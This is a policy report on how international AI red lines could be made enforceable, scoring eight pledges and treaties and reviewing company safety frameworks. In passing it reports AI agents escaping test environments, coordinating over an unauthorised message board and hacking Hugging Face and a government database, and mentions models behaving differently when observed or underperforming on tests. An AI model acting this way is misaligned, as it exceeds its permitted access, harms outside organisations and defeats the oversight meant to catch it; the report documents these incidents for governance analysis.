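# How international AI red lines could be made enforceable

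## What is an AI red line, and what makes one enforceable?

An AI red line is a prohibition on a use or behaviour of artificial intelligence that should hold under all circumstances. Common proposals would prohibit AI systems from launching nuclear weapons, copying themselves without permission, or helping anyone build a biological weapon. Most AI regulation instead weighs risks against benefits and attaches conditions. For example, a company may sell a diagnostic tool to hospitals if it tests the tool first.

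The most widely used definition of an AI red line comes from the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched at the United Nations in September 2025. The definition covers AI uses and behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Governments, scientists and companies have endorsed many such lines in general terms, but they have much less often decided what would count as a violation, who would detect it and what would happen next.

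### Uses and behaviours

A use red line limits what people and organisations may do with AI, even when the AI system is capable of the task. The Global Call's examples include giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons and using AI for mass surveillance.

A behaviour red line limits what an AI system itself may do or be able to do, whatever its instructions. For example, it might prohibit a system from copying itself to other machines without authorisation, or from giving detailed help with a biological weapon to a user who asks for it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, says that such a line has to hold even against "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

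The same harm can cross a red line on how people use AI or one on how AI systems behave. A police force that uses AI to monitor every camera in a city crosses a use line. A household assistant that starts tracking the neighbours because its owner asked it to keep the house safe crosses a behaviour line. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, Stuart Russell and eight other experts expect the two to need different kinds of rule. Limits on use would mostly work like other limits on human conduct, through penalties after a violation. Limits on behaviour could also work through design requirements that a system must meet before it goes into service, as aircraft must.

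The distinction between red lines on uses and red lines on behaviours is less clear in law, because no court can fine a model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) rejects a simple split between the two because legislatures overwhelmingly regulate people and companies. Red lines on behaviours therefore tend to become duties on developers. For instance, the Global Call's red line on self-replication would prohibit developing or deploying systems capable of it.

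### Frontier models, evaluations and compute

Most behaviour red lines target frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A general-purpose model can write, program and answer questions about chemistry, whereas older systems did a single task. Developers in the United States and China build most of the leading models. A model acquires its capabilities largely in training, and every product that another firm builds on it inherits them. This is the main argument for regulating the model as well as the product.

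An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might give the model a hacking exercise, or run an uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task with and without the model's help. The tests also carry risks. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unauthorized action against real systems and people.

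Compute means the chips and computing operations that developers use to train or run AI. It appeals to lawmakers because it is a number that developers can estimate before anyone knows what the finished model can do. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). A 2025 California law starts its category of frontier models at 10^26. But compute is only a proxy for capability. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) summarises a December 2025 meeting in London where experts pointed out that better algorithms may deliver dangerous abilities with far less compute.

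### Capabilities, actions and outcomes

Suppose governments want to keep AI from causing blackouts. A capability prohibition would outlaw any model that can attack a power grid. An action prohibition would outlaw the attack, whether a person ordered it or an AI agent started it unprompted. An outcome prohibition would outlaw the blackout, however it came about.

Whether a red line prohibits a capability, an action or an outcome largely decides when an enforcer can step in. Testers can look for a capability while the model is still inside the company. A prohibited action can't be detected until a person or system starts to carry it out. A good monitor might interrupt an attack halfway, but by then the model is already in use. A prohibited outcome is detected through the damage it causes. Schwab and colleagues match each type to a different means of enforcement: evaluation in advance for capabilities,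 policing of conduct for uses, and incident reports and liability for outcomes.

Enforcing a rule after the harm is done is tolerable in most cases. Courts punish fraud after it happens, and the prospect of punishment deters some future offenders. Waiting makes little sense for an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can switch off, because the harm may be irreparable. Yet existing prohibitions mostly address uses of AI. Schwab and colleagues counted 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, of which 90 address a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome.

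Capability bans also have serious drawbacks. Skill at finding software flaws helps people who repair software as well as people who break into it, and a ban takes it from both. Tests can also miss a banned capability. The experts at the London meeting worried about models that behave differently when observed. The OECD essay argues that developers should prove in advance that their systems will stay within the lines, but concedes that for many current language models "probably they cannot". It says those developers should rethink their designs. Taken literally, that standard would keep many of today's models off the market.

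Drafters often mix the types within one sentence. The IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a 2024 meeting of leading AI scientists in Beijing, holds that no AI system should be "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses". Checking whether a system is "able to" do this requires a test before release, but "serious financial losses" are an outcome, so the tester would have to forecast the cost of an attack that has not happened. The same statement's line on power-seeking covers actions, and holds that no system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". Someone would have to watch the system at work and decide what "unduly" means.

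### Five conditions for enforcement

Any enforceable prohibition, such as a road speed limit, has a definition of the violation, a way to measure it, a way for outsiders to verify compliance, a consequence for violations, and a body responsible for each step.

| Condition | The question it answers | A 50 km/h speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What counts as a violation? | Driving faster than 50 km/h on the marked stretch |
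| Measurement | How can anyone tell? | A calibrated radar device gives the speed |
| Outside verification | How can someone other than the driver check? | Police and roadside cameras take their own readings |
| Consequence | What follows a violation? | A fine, and loss of the licence for repeated offences |
| Responsible bodies | Who carries out each step? | A road authority sets the limit, a laboratory certifies the radar, police check speeds and a court hears disputes |

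Measurement and verification are easy to confuse. A driver can measure the car's speed with a speedometer, but the police do not rely on the driver's word. AI companies are in the driver's position when they test their own models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls verification essential to timely and effective enforcement, for domestic regulation as much as for treaties. Lawmakers often leave it out. In the sample that Schwab and colleagues studied, 56 percent of the prohibitions do not specify who would notice a breach. Of the remainder, only 14 percent identify a monitor other than the regulated party.

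Other lists of requirements overlap with this one. The World Economic Forum article by Russell and others calls for clarity, obvious unacceptability and universality. Clarity covers definition and measurement, while the other two have more to do with which lines the world might accept than with how to enforce them. The Global Call proposes that any treaty include a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification and an independent body to oversee both. It leaves penalties mainly to national governments.

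The sentence "AI must remain under human control" meets none of the five conditions as a prohibition. Few people would object to it, and real declarations contain similar statements, such as the principle "Humanity must remain in control" in the Future of Life Institute's *Pro Human AI Declaration*.

The sentence does not define a violation. An officer who approves eighty targets an hour from a list drawn up by an AI system could be seen as in control or as merely approving the system's choices. The sentence also includes no test for measuring control. An inspector could time how fast an operator can stop the system or count how often staff overrule its advice, but a system might pass the first test and fail the second. Outsiders get no right to see the logs they would need, there is no penalty for a violation, and no agency or court is responsible for deciding whether one has occurred.

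More precise wording helps make a red line enforceable, but it isn't enough. One of the Global Call's examples would prohibit the development of AI systems that people cannot shut down immediately if meaningful human control over them is lost. An engineer can time a shutdown, but the rule still depends on "meaningful human control", the vaguest part of the earlier wording. This disputed standard requires that a person truly decides and does not only approve what a machine does.

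Vague principles can influence behaviour even without enforcement, by shaping what engineers regard as normal and giving critics something to hold a company to. But red lines matter most when somebody has a strong reason to cross them, such as a company that is losing to a competitor or a government at war, and good habits offer little protection in those cases.

### Binding agreements, and how they reach companies

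Governments can put a red line into a binding or a non-binding agreement. A state that breaks a binding agreement, normally a treaty, commits a legal wrong against the other parties under international law. A non-binding agreement, such as a summit declaration, carries only political weight. The call for control of frontier AI that 22 political leaders endorsed in September 2026 is non-binding. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that it creates no UN agency, sets no technical thresholds and requires no testing. States sometimes postpone the choice, as they did at talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026, where they gave themselves two more years to develop proposals that could take either form, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

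A treaty can be binding but unenforceable if it obliges states to honour a principle that nobody can measure. Precision doesn't depend on legal force, since even a voluntary pledge can contain an exact number. Governments also hesitate over commitments that have no legal force. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding pledge. A UN researcher who advised on the process said some states were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies, according to Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*. If that is right, the precision that enforcement needs deters some states from signing even when a commitment is non-binding.

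A state that signs a treaty is fully bound only after it ratifies the treaty and the treaty enters into force. Ratification is a government's formal consent, usually given after approval at home. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. LexBlog explained that the treaty enters into force about three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by the organisation's member states. By late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which is not a member state.

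Under the Vienna Convention, the treaty that governs treaties, the signatories must therefore avoid acts that would defeat the agreement's purpose, but they need not yet carry it out. The legal scholar Mujib Jimoh calls this "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio's Hungarian article *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* ("Easy to sign, harder to keep", 2026). The agreement has the form of a treaty but has so far served mostly as a signal.

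Treaties bind states, but private companies build most frontier models, so treaties usually reach companies through national law. A government joins the treaty, passes or adapts legislation to carry it out, and then licenses, inspects and fines companies. The Council of Europe (2024) convention follows this route but leaves governments a good deal of choice. Article 1 requires each party to adopt or maintain measures that give effect to the treaty. Article 3 applies the treaty's rules directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a government may either apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which. Norway chose to apply the principles, the EU will apply them through its AI Act, and Ukraine opted for other measures. Companies in different countries can therefore have different duties under the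 same treaty.

The Council of Europe's AI convention does not itself prohibit any use of AI. Article 16 requires each party only to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The OECD essay overstates the text when it credits the convention with a moratorium on AI that is incompatible with human rights. The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

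National law also stops at the limits of a state's jurisdiction. A developer based in a country that stays out of a treaty will feel its effects mainly where it sells or operates in countries that joined. The frontier AI companies have their headquarters outside all twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, so these governments can control only access to their own markets.

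## What have governments and companies agreed, and how much has been carried out?

Apart from the Council of Europe's convention, most of what governments, scientists and companies have agreed about AI red lines is voluntary. Of eight statements and pledges made between 2021 and November 2026, several have impressive lists of signatories, but none has all five parts of an enforceable prohibition. Companies have kept their own promises unevenly, and some have rewritten them.

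### Pledges from 2021 to 2024

In November 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, under which AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour and treating them better or worse as a result. The Global Call counts this among the prohibitions that states have already adopted. That overstates its force, because UNESCO recommendations are not binding and this one leaves open how much surveillance counts as "mass". A government with face-recognition cameras in every railway station could claim that this is not mass surveillance because it is only looking for criminals. Each state monitors its own conduct, so no outsider has the authority to overrule that claim.

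The statement that AI scientists signed at the IDAIS meeting in Beijing in March 2024 is much more specific. Besides its lines on cyberattacks and power-seeking, it would forbid any AI system to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". It would also forbid systems that substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross another line. All the other lines depend on tests that a deceptive system could undermine.

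The Beijing scientists also proposed a way to enforce their red lines. Governments would register AI models and training runs above a set level of compute or capability, and developers would have to demonstrate that their systems will not cross a line. International auditors would then judge each country's regulations, and access to global markets would depend on the result. The scientists also asked developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Loss of market access is a serious penalty, and few other texts on AI red lines contain one, but the scientists have no power to close markets or make companies register their models.

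Companies made their most important joint promise in May 2024, when sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to "set out thresholds" beyond which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This is an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model reaches a named capability, either named safeguards must be in place or work must stop.

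As written, the Seoul promise comes close to a red line, but each company chooses its own thresholds, runs its own tests and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise while accepting very different levels of danger.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quoted the White House statement and reported that the official Chinese summary echoed it. It was the first time the two governments had addressed nuclear arms and AI together in this way. Their formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 apparently did not touch on nuclear decisions.

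The Lima statement is clearer than most because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which very few people can ever take. But it doesn't define human "control" over that decision. Suppose an AI system sorts radar warnings and tells a president that missiles will land in nine minutes. The president still decides, but relies almost entirely on the system's account of events. The statement doesn't settle whether that counts as control, and Asia Financial found it unclear whether any further talks would follow. Two years later, in November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that integrating AI with nuclear command systems would be a recipe for catastrophe, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

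### The Global Call and its deadline

The Global Call of September 2025 added a deadline, urging governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. It asks that the lines be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Some signatories work for companies that the red lines would restrict, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation.

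The campaign does not ask its supporters to endorse any particular red line. Its organisers offer examples and leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. This made it easier to collect signatures from people who would disagree about the details. The three hundred signatories therefore agree that there should be red lines, but may not agree on where to draw any of them.

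The campaign's plan was also more modest than its headline demand. The Global Call hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and that a UN dialogue in Geneva in July would produce a list of clear and verifiable ones. It hoped that by the end of the year, either the UN General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing governments would launch them. Even if everything had gone to plan, treaty negotiations would only have been starting at the end of 2026, and enforcement mechanisms would have come later.

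### Three agreements in the autumn of 2026

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026. It includes the sentence "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control". As a prohibition, that sentence has the same problems as the vaguer principles that came before it. The requests that follow are more practical. The 22 leaders want companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also want governments to share reports of serious safety incidents.

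The leaders also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, meaning a stated level of ability at which an obligation takes effect. The leaders do not propose what those states could then order anyone to do. Guterres welcomed the idea and repeated it almost word for word, the Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reported. The Hindustan Times noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at the launch, and the first two are home to most of the leading developers.

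Eight days later, President Donald Trump and leaders of the American companies Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Each company promised to set up four layers of control: internal controls to monitor its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them independently, and a board committee to oversee the whole arrangement. Several executives, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, attended the meeting without signing, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

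One clause of the Accord resembles a behaviour red line. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the clause, which requires each company to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The companies had good reason to include it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems from a test environment, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. But the word "unintended" narrows the clause, because a model that breaks into a hospital's network on a criminal's instructions has arguably done what its user intended.

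The Accord provides stronger outside checks than most of the earlier texts, but they are weaker than they first appear. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies will hire their own auditors and develop the standards among themselves. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and wanted the companies to police themselves. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as a change of direction from June, when the president had ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government itself would examine frontier models before release.

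The companies have at least accepted deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that they would form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance by the later date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). It is therefore too early to judge whether they have carried out the Accord.

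Trump and Xi reached the latest understanding, on military uses of AI, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from an interview US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave CNBC the next day. He first said both presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He later said they agreed that "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports both versions. The second is much narrower in practice, because an army makes thousands of small targeting decisions for every major operation it launches.

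Neither version appears in a written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says the Chinese state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The agreement covers far more than the Lima statement did, but "involved" is a weaker word than "control", because it includes a general who presses a button when the software recommends it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure may come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

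### How the eight texts score

The table below compares each text with the five conditions for an enforceable prohibition. "Partly" means that the text meets the condition incompletely or leaves it to the party that made the promise. "Proposed" means that the signatories ask someone else to create what the condition requires.

| Text | Definition | Measurement | Outside verification | Consequence | Responsible bodies |
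|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | Partly: names two uses without precise limits | No | No | No | Partly: each state monitors itself |
| IDAIS statement (March 2024) | Partly: five lines, some of them vague | Proposed: tests still to be developed | Proposed: international audit of national rules | Proposed: loss of market access | Proposed: regulators and new international bodies |
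| Seoul Commitments (May 2024) | Partly: each company sets its own thresholds | Partly: each company's own tests | No | Partly: the company stops its own work | Partly: the company itself |
| Biden–Xi statement (November 2024) | Partly: one decision, but "control" is undefined | No | No | No | No |
| Global Call (September 2025) | No: examples only | No | Proposed: independent audits | Proposed: national penalties | Proposed: national regulators and an international body |
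| Finland–Norway call (September 2026) | No | Proposed: tests before release | Proposed: independent evaluators and a UN-linked institution | Proposed: a meeting of states | Proposed: the same institution |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Partly: no "unintended" hacking | Partly: each company's own controls | Partly: an auditor that the company hires | No | Yes: internal team, auditor and board committee |
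| Trump–Xi understanding (November 2026) | No: no published text | No | No | No | No |

These scores involve some judgement. A more lenient reader might give the Lima statement full marks for its definition, since everyone knows what it means to use a nuclear weapon. But no plausible rescoring would fill the consequences column, because penalties have only been proposed, and the Seoul signatories' promise to stop work relies on each company to enforce it on itself.

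The most complete design comes from people with no power to carry it out, while Biden, Trump and Xi, who command the forces their understandings concern, specified almost nothing. Eight texts are too few to prove a rule, and the White House Accord is a partial exception. But the pattern makes sense, because a precise promise restricts the people who have to keep it more than a vague one does.

### Where the deadline stands

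In early December 2026, a few weeks before the Global Call's deadline, governments have no international agreement on AI red lines of the kind it demanded. On 23 November, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General Guterres asked member states to "begin discussions" on a common framework for managing AI risks, dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported. He wants them to finish it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That would be November 2027, almost a year after the Global Call's deadline and well after Guterres has left office.

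A risk management framework need not prohibit anything. It could consist entirely of shared testing methods and incident reports, which would help detect violations of a red line but wouldn't create one. The summit's final document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Guterres also wanted governments to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons in 2026, but the Geneva talks missed that goal too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

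The campaign can still claim some progress. Its organisers held six workshops in five countries and met diplomats from more than twenty. According to the Global Call, participants at every workshop arrived separately at the same six areas of concern:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI systems
- offensive hacking
- lethal autonomous weapons
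- mass manipulation
- the safety of children

Agreement on topics is a useful start, but those who agree on topics may still disagree on wording. The campaign's supporters also probably attended because they already took these risks seriously.

Diplomats talk about AI more than they used to. At the General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 speeches raised the subject, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The same week, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, including loss of control. A UN scientific panel, set up to give all countries the same evidence, published a brief on those risks. The United States and China had also made what the Center calls a narrow deal on AI incidents.

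A smaller coalition may offer another route. President Emmanuel Macron told the Barbados summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security, dpa-AFX reported. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles before they can sell in signatory countries, but he had not announced a rule requiring this. The Beijing scientists proposed a similar penalty in 2024, and a head of state now supports the idea.

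### Have companies kept their promises?

In July 2023, leading AI developers made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and others joined later, bringing the total to 16 companies. They promised to test their models' security internally and with outsiders, share information, and develop technology for detecting AI-generated content.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used a rubric to score companies on public evidence that they had met their commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, took the top six places, each with at least 60 percent. So the leading developers did much of what they had promised, or at least published evidence that they had.

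Because the study relied on public evidence, a company that tested its models thoroughly but kept quiet about it could score close to zero. A company could also score too high by announcing a programme that amounted to little. The researchers could not settle such cases because many of the commitments were vague and the White House had created no mechanism to monitor them. More than two years after the first companies signed, it was still "highly uncertain" from public information what they had done to fulfil their promises.

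It is also hard to tell whether the pledges changed anything. Companies test their products for commercial reasons, and some of the promised work was probably under way already. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* raised this doubt in November 2024, after Trump's election, when it asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their promises to the outgoing administration. Only some explicitly said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. A company that did not answer had not necessarily abandoned its commitments, but a promise made to one president is evidently a weak basis for a permanent limit.

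Under the Seoul Commitments, twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they look for and what they will do if they find them. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Some include rules for stopping development. The Global Call cites OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of a model with critical hacking abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. Under that wording, OpenAI itself would write the standards it must meet to resume development.

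*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve documents against risk management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for the Canadian developer Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Many of the commitments were too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do in a crisis, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

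The researchers concede that low scores may be natural in a young field, since aviation had decades to develop its methods. They also calculated that a company would score 54 percent, three times the median, if it copied the best practice that any of the twelve had already adopted on each point. This is perhaps their most useful result, because it doesn't depend on the comparison with aviation. At least one AI company has already found each practice in that total feasible.

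OpenAI's 83 percent and Anthropic's 34 percent are not comparable, because the White House study measured whether companies had done what they promised, while Stelling and colleagues assessed how good the promises were. A company can score well in the White House study by promising little. Stelling and colleagues studied documents, so their scores would not show whether a company ignored an excellent framework after publishing it.

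The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on a wider range of conduct. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+, and five of the eight companies received a D or lower. The institute campaigns for stricter rules on AI, which is a reason for some caution about the absolute grades. The ranking is more credible, since Anthropic and OpenAI also lead the other two studies.

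### Why companies have loosened their limits

Companies can abandon red lines they set for themselves. In 2018 Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped the list from its AI Principles in February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should win. They argued that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together, including on national security.

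In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the decision publicly, and its safeguards would have to remain more protective than the competitor's. Even with these conditions, the least careful developer can influence how strict OpenAI's safeguards are.

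Anthropic retreated furthest from what it had promised. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, replaced that unilateral commitment with published safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It added that tests often don't show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that no company could meet some of the strictest security requirements alone.

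These explanations are convenient for companies that want to keep selling AI, and outsiders cannot check how much each reason mattered. They still have some merit, because a pause by one company does little about a danger that its rivals are also creating. All three companies pointed to competitors, and if they meant it, they should prefer a common rule that binds those competitors too. The White House Accord is only a small step towards such a rule. Its signatories accept that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

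### When companies have acted on their limits

Companies have sometimes kept to their self-imposed limits even when these were burdensome. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, though it had not shown that the model was that dangerous. The policy worked as an if-then commitment should, since uncertainty about the danger was enough to trigger the stricter safeguards.

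In early 2026, Anthropic refused to remove limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War (the Pentagon). According to the Global Call, more than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their employers to hold the same limits. The government then penalized Anthropic, which had kept its red line, by designating it a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September.

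OpenAI paused some of its training after security incidents involving its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to the UN scientific panel's account, as summarised by the NYU Center on International Cooperation, a swarm of these agents escaped from their test environments in July 2026, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Australia's prime minister later disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. In August the company announced the two-week pause, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026).

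A longer interruption came after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

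OpenAI's September pause shows that a leading developer can stop its most valuable work for eleven days and then resume. That weakens the claim that competition makes any halt impossible, though the pause was short and OpenAI chose when to end it. OpenAI also decided for itself that the incident was serious enough to justify stopping and that the new safeguards were good enough to resume. None of the eight texts gave anyone outside the company a say in either decision.

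## How can a prohibition be written precisely enough to test?

Governments would have to specify in advance what triggers a halt to a model if they don't want to leave that decision to its developer. They could base the trigger on training compute, the model's capabilities, the estimated risk, the system's observed behaviour, how people use it, or the harm that results.

### Six places to draw the line

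| Line drawn by | What an inspector measures | When a violation shows | How people evade it, or how it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Number of computing operations | Before or during training | Better algorithms need less compute |
| Capability | Performance in evaluations | After training, ideally before release | Weak tests, or a model that underperforms on purpose |
| Estimated risk | Probability of a harm times its severity | When someone does the calculation | Favourable assumptions |
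| Observed behaviour | Records of what the system did | During testing or use | Missing records or hidden actions |
| Use | What people do with the system, and why | When someone discovers the use | A new label for the same activity |
| Outcome | Damage | After the harm | Disputes about the cause |

Compute gives the earliest warning. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations. The drafters would have preferred to limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. They set the cap a little below the compute used for strong models of August 2025, such as the Chinese DeepSeek-V3, which took about three times the proposed limit. Better algorithms would soon make such a cap too high, so the draft also restricts research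 on algorithms. This closes the loophole but has a considerable drawback, because the treaty would then also limit what scientists may study.

A capability threshold is more directly tied to the danger, but it depends on thorough tests and on models behaving the same whether or not they are being observed.

Aviation regulators set limits on estimated risk, requiring that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. For AI, multiplying probability by severity can mislead. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people has the same expected death toll as the certain death of a thousand, yet few governments would treat them alike. The probabilities are also mostly guesswork. If one analyst puts the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic at 1 in 1,000 a year and another at 1 in 100,000, the same model could be prohibited under the first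 estimate and allowed under the second.

Risk estimates are also hard to reconcile with the idea of a red line. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces intolerable-risk thresholds partly to the ethics of absolute constraints, which forbid accepting a small chance of disaster in exchange for a benefit. The estimates are probably more useful earlier, when governments could choose a tolerable probability of catastrophe and ask specialists which capability would exceed it.

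### The candidate lines from London

The December 2025 meeting in London produced candidate red lines of several of these types, according to The Future Society. The 76 experts, from 16 countries, covered most of the areas on the Global Call's list and added two: AI control of critical infrastructure, and human rights and justice. The lines had notable support in the discussions but not full consensus.

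Limits on access are the easiest to test. One such limit would let an AI system recommend an action in a power grid or a large financial system but never carry it out without a person. An inspector can check which permissions the system has. But the experts warned that a capable model might find a backdoor or persuade someone to act for it.

Several other red lines prohibit a use of AI, such as deciding criminal sentences or monitoring people because of their political beliefs. These prohibitions should still be clear in thirty years, since courts will still know what a criminal sentence is. But a government can evade the ban on political monitoring by describing its surveillance as crime prevention.

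The red line on persuasion is much harder to test. It would keep off the market any system that could shift beliefs or create emotional attachments on a scale that threatens the autonomy of a large proportion of users. The experts could not settle what counts as "material" manipulation, or how to prove that a system caused psychological harm, which may appear late and differ from person to person. Several feared that nobody would ever act if companies could insist on quantifiable evidence first.

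An uplift study of persuasion, along with a test of the AI by itself, could supply some of that evidence. It could make "superhuman persuasion" a measurable claim, for instance that a system changes more minds than the best human persuaders do. Politicians would still have to set the limit on how many minds a system may change.

### If-then commitments

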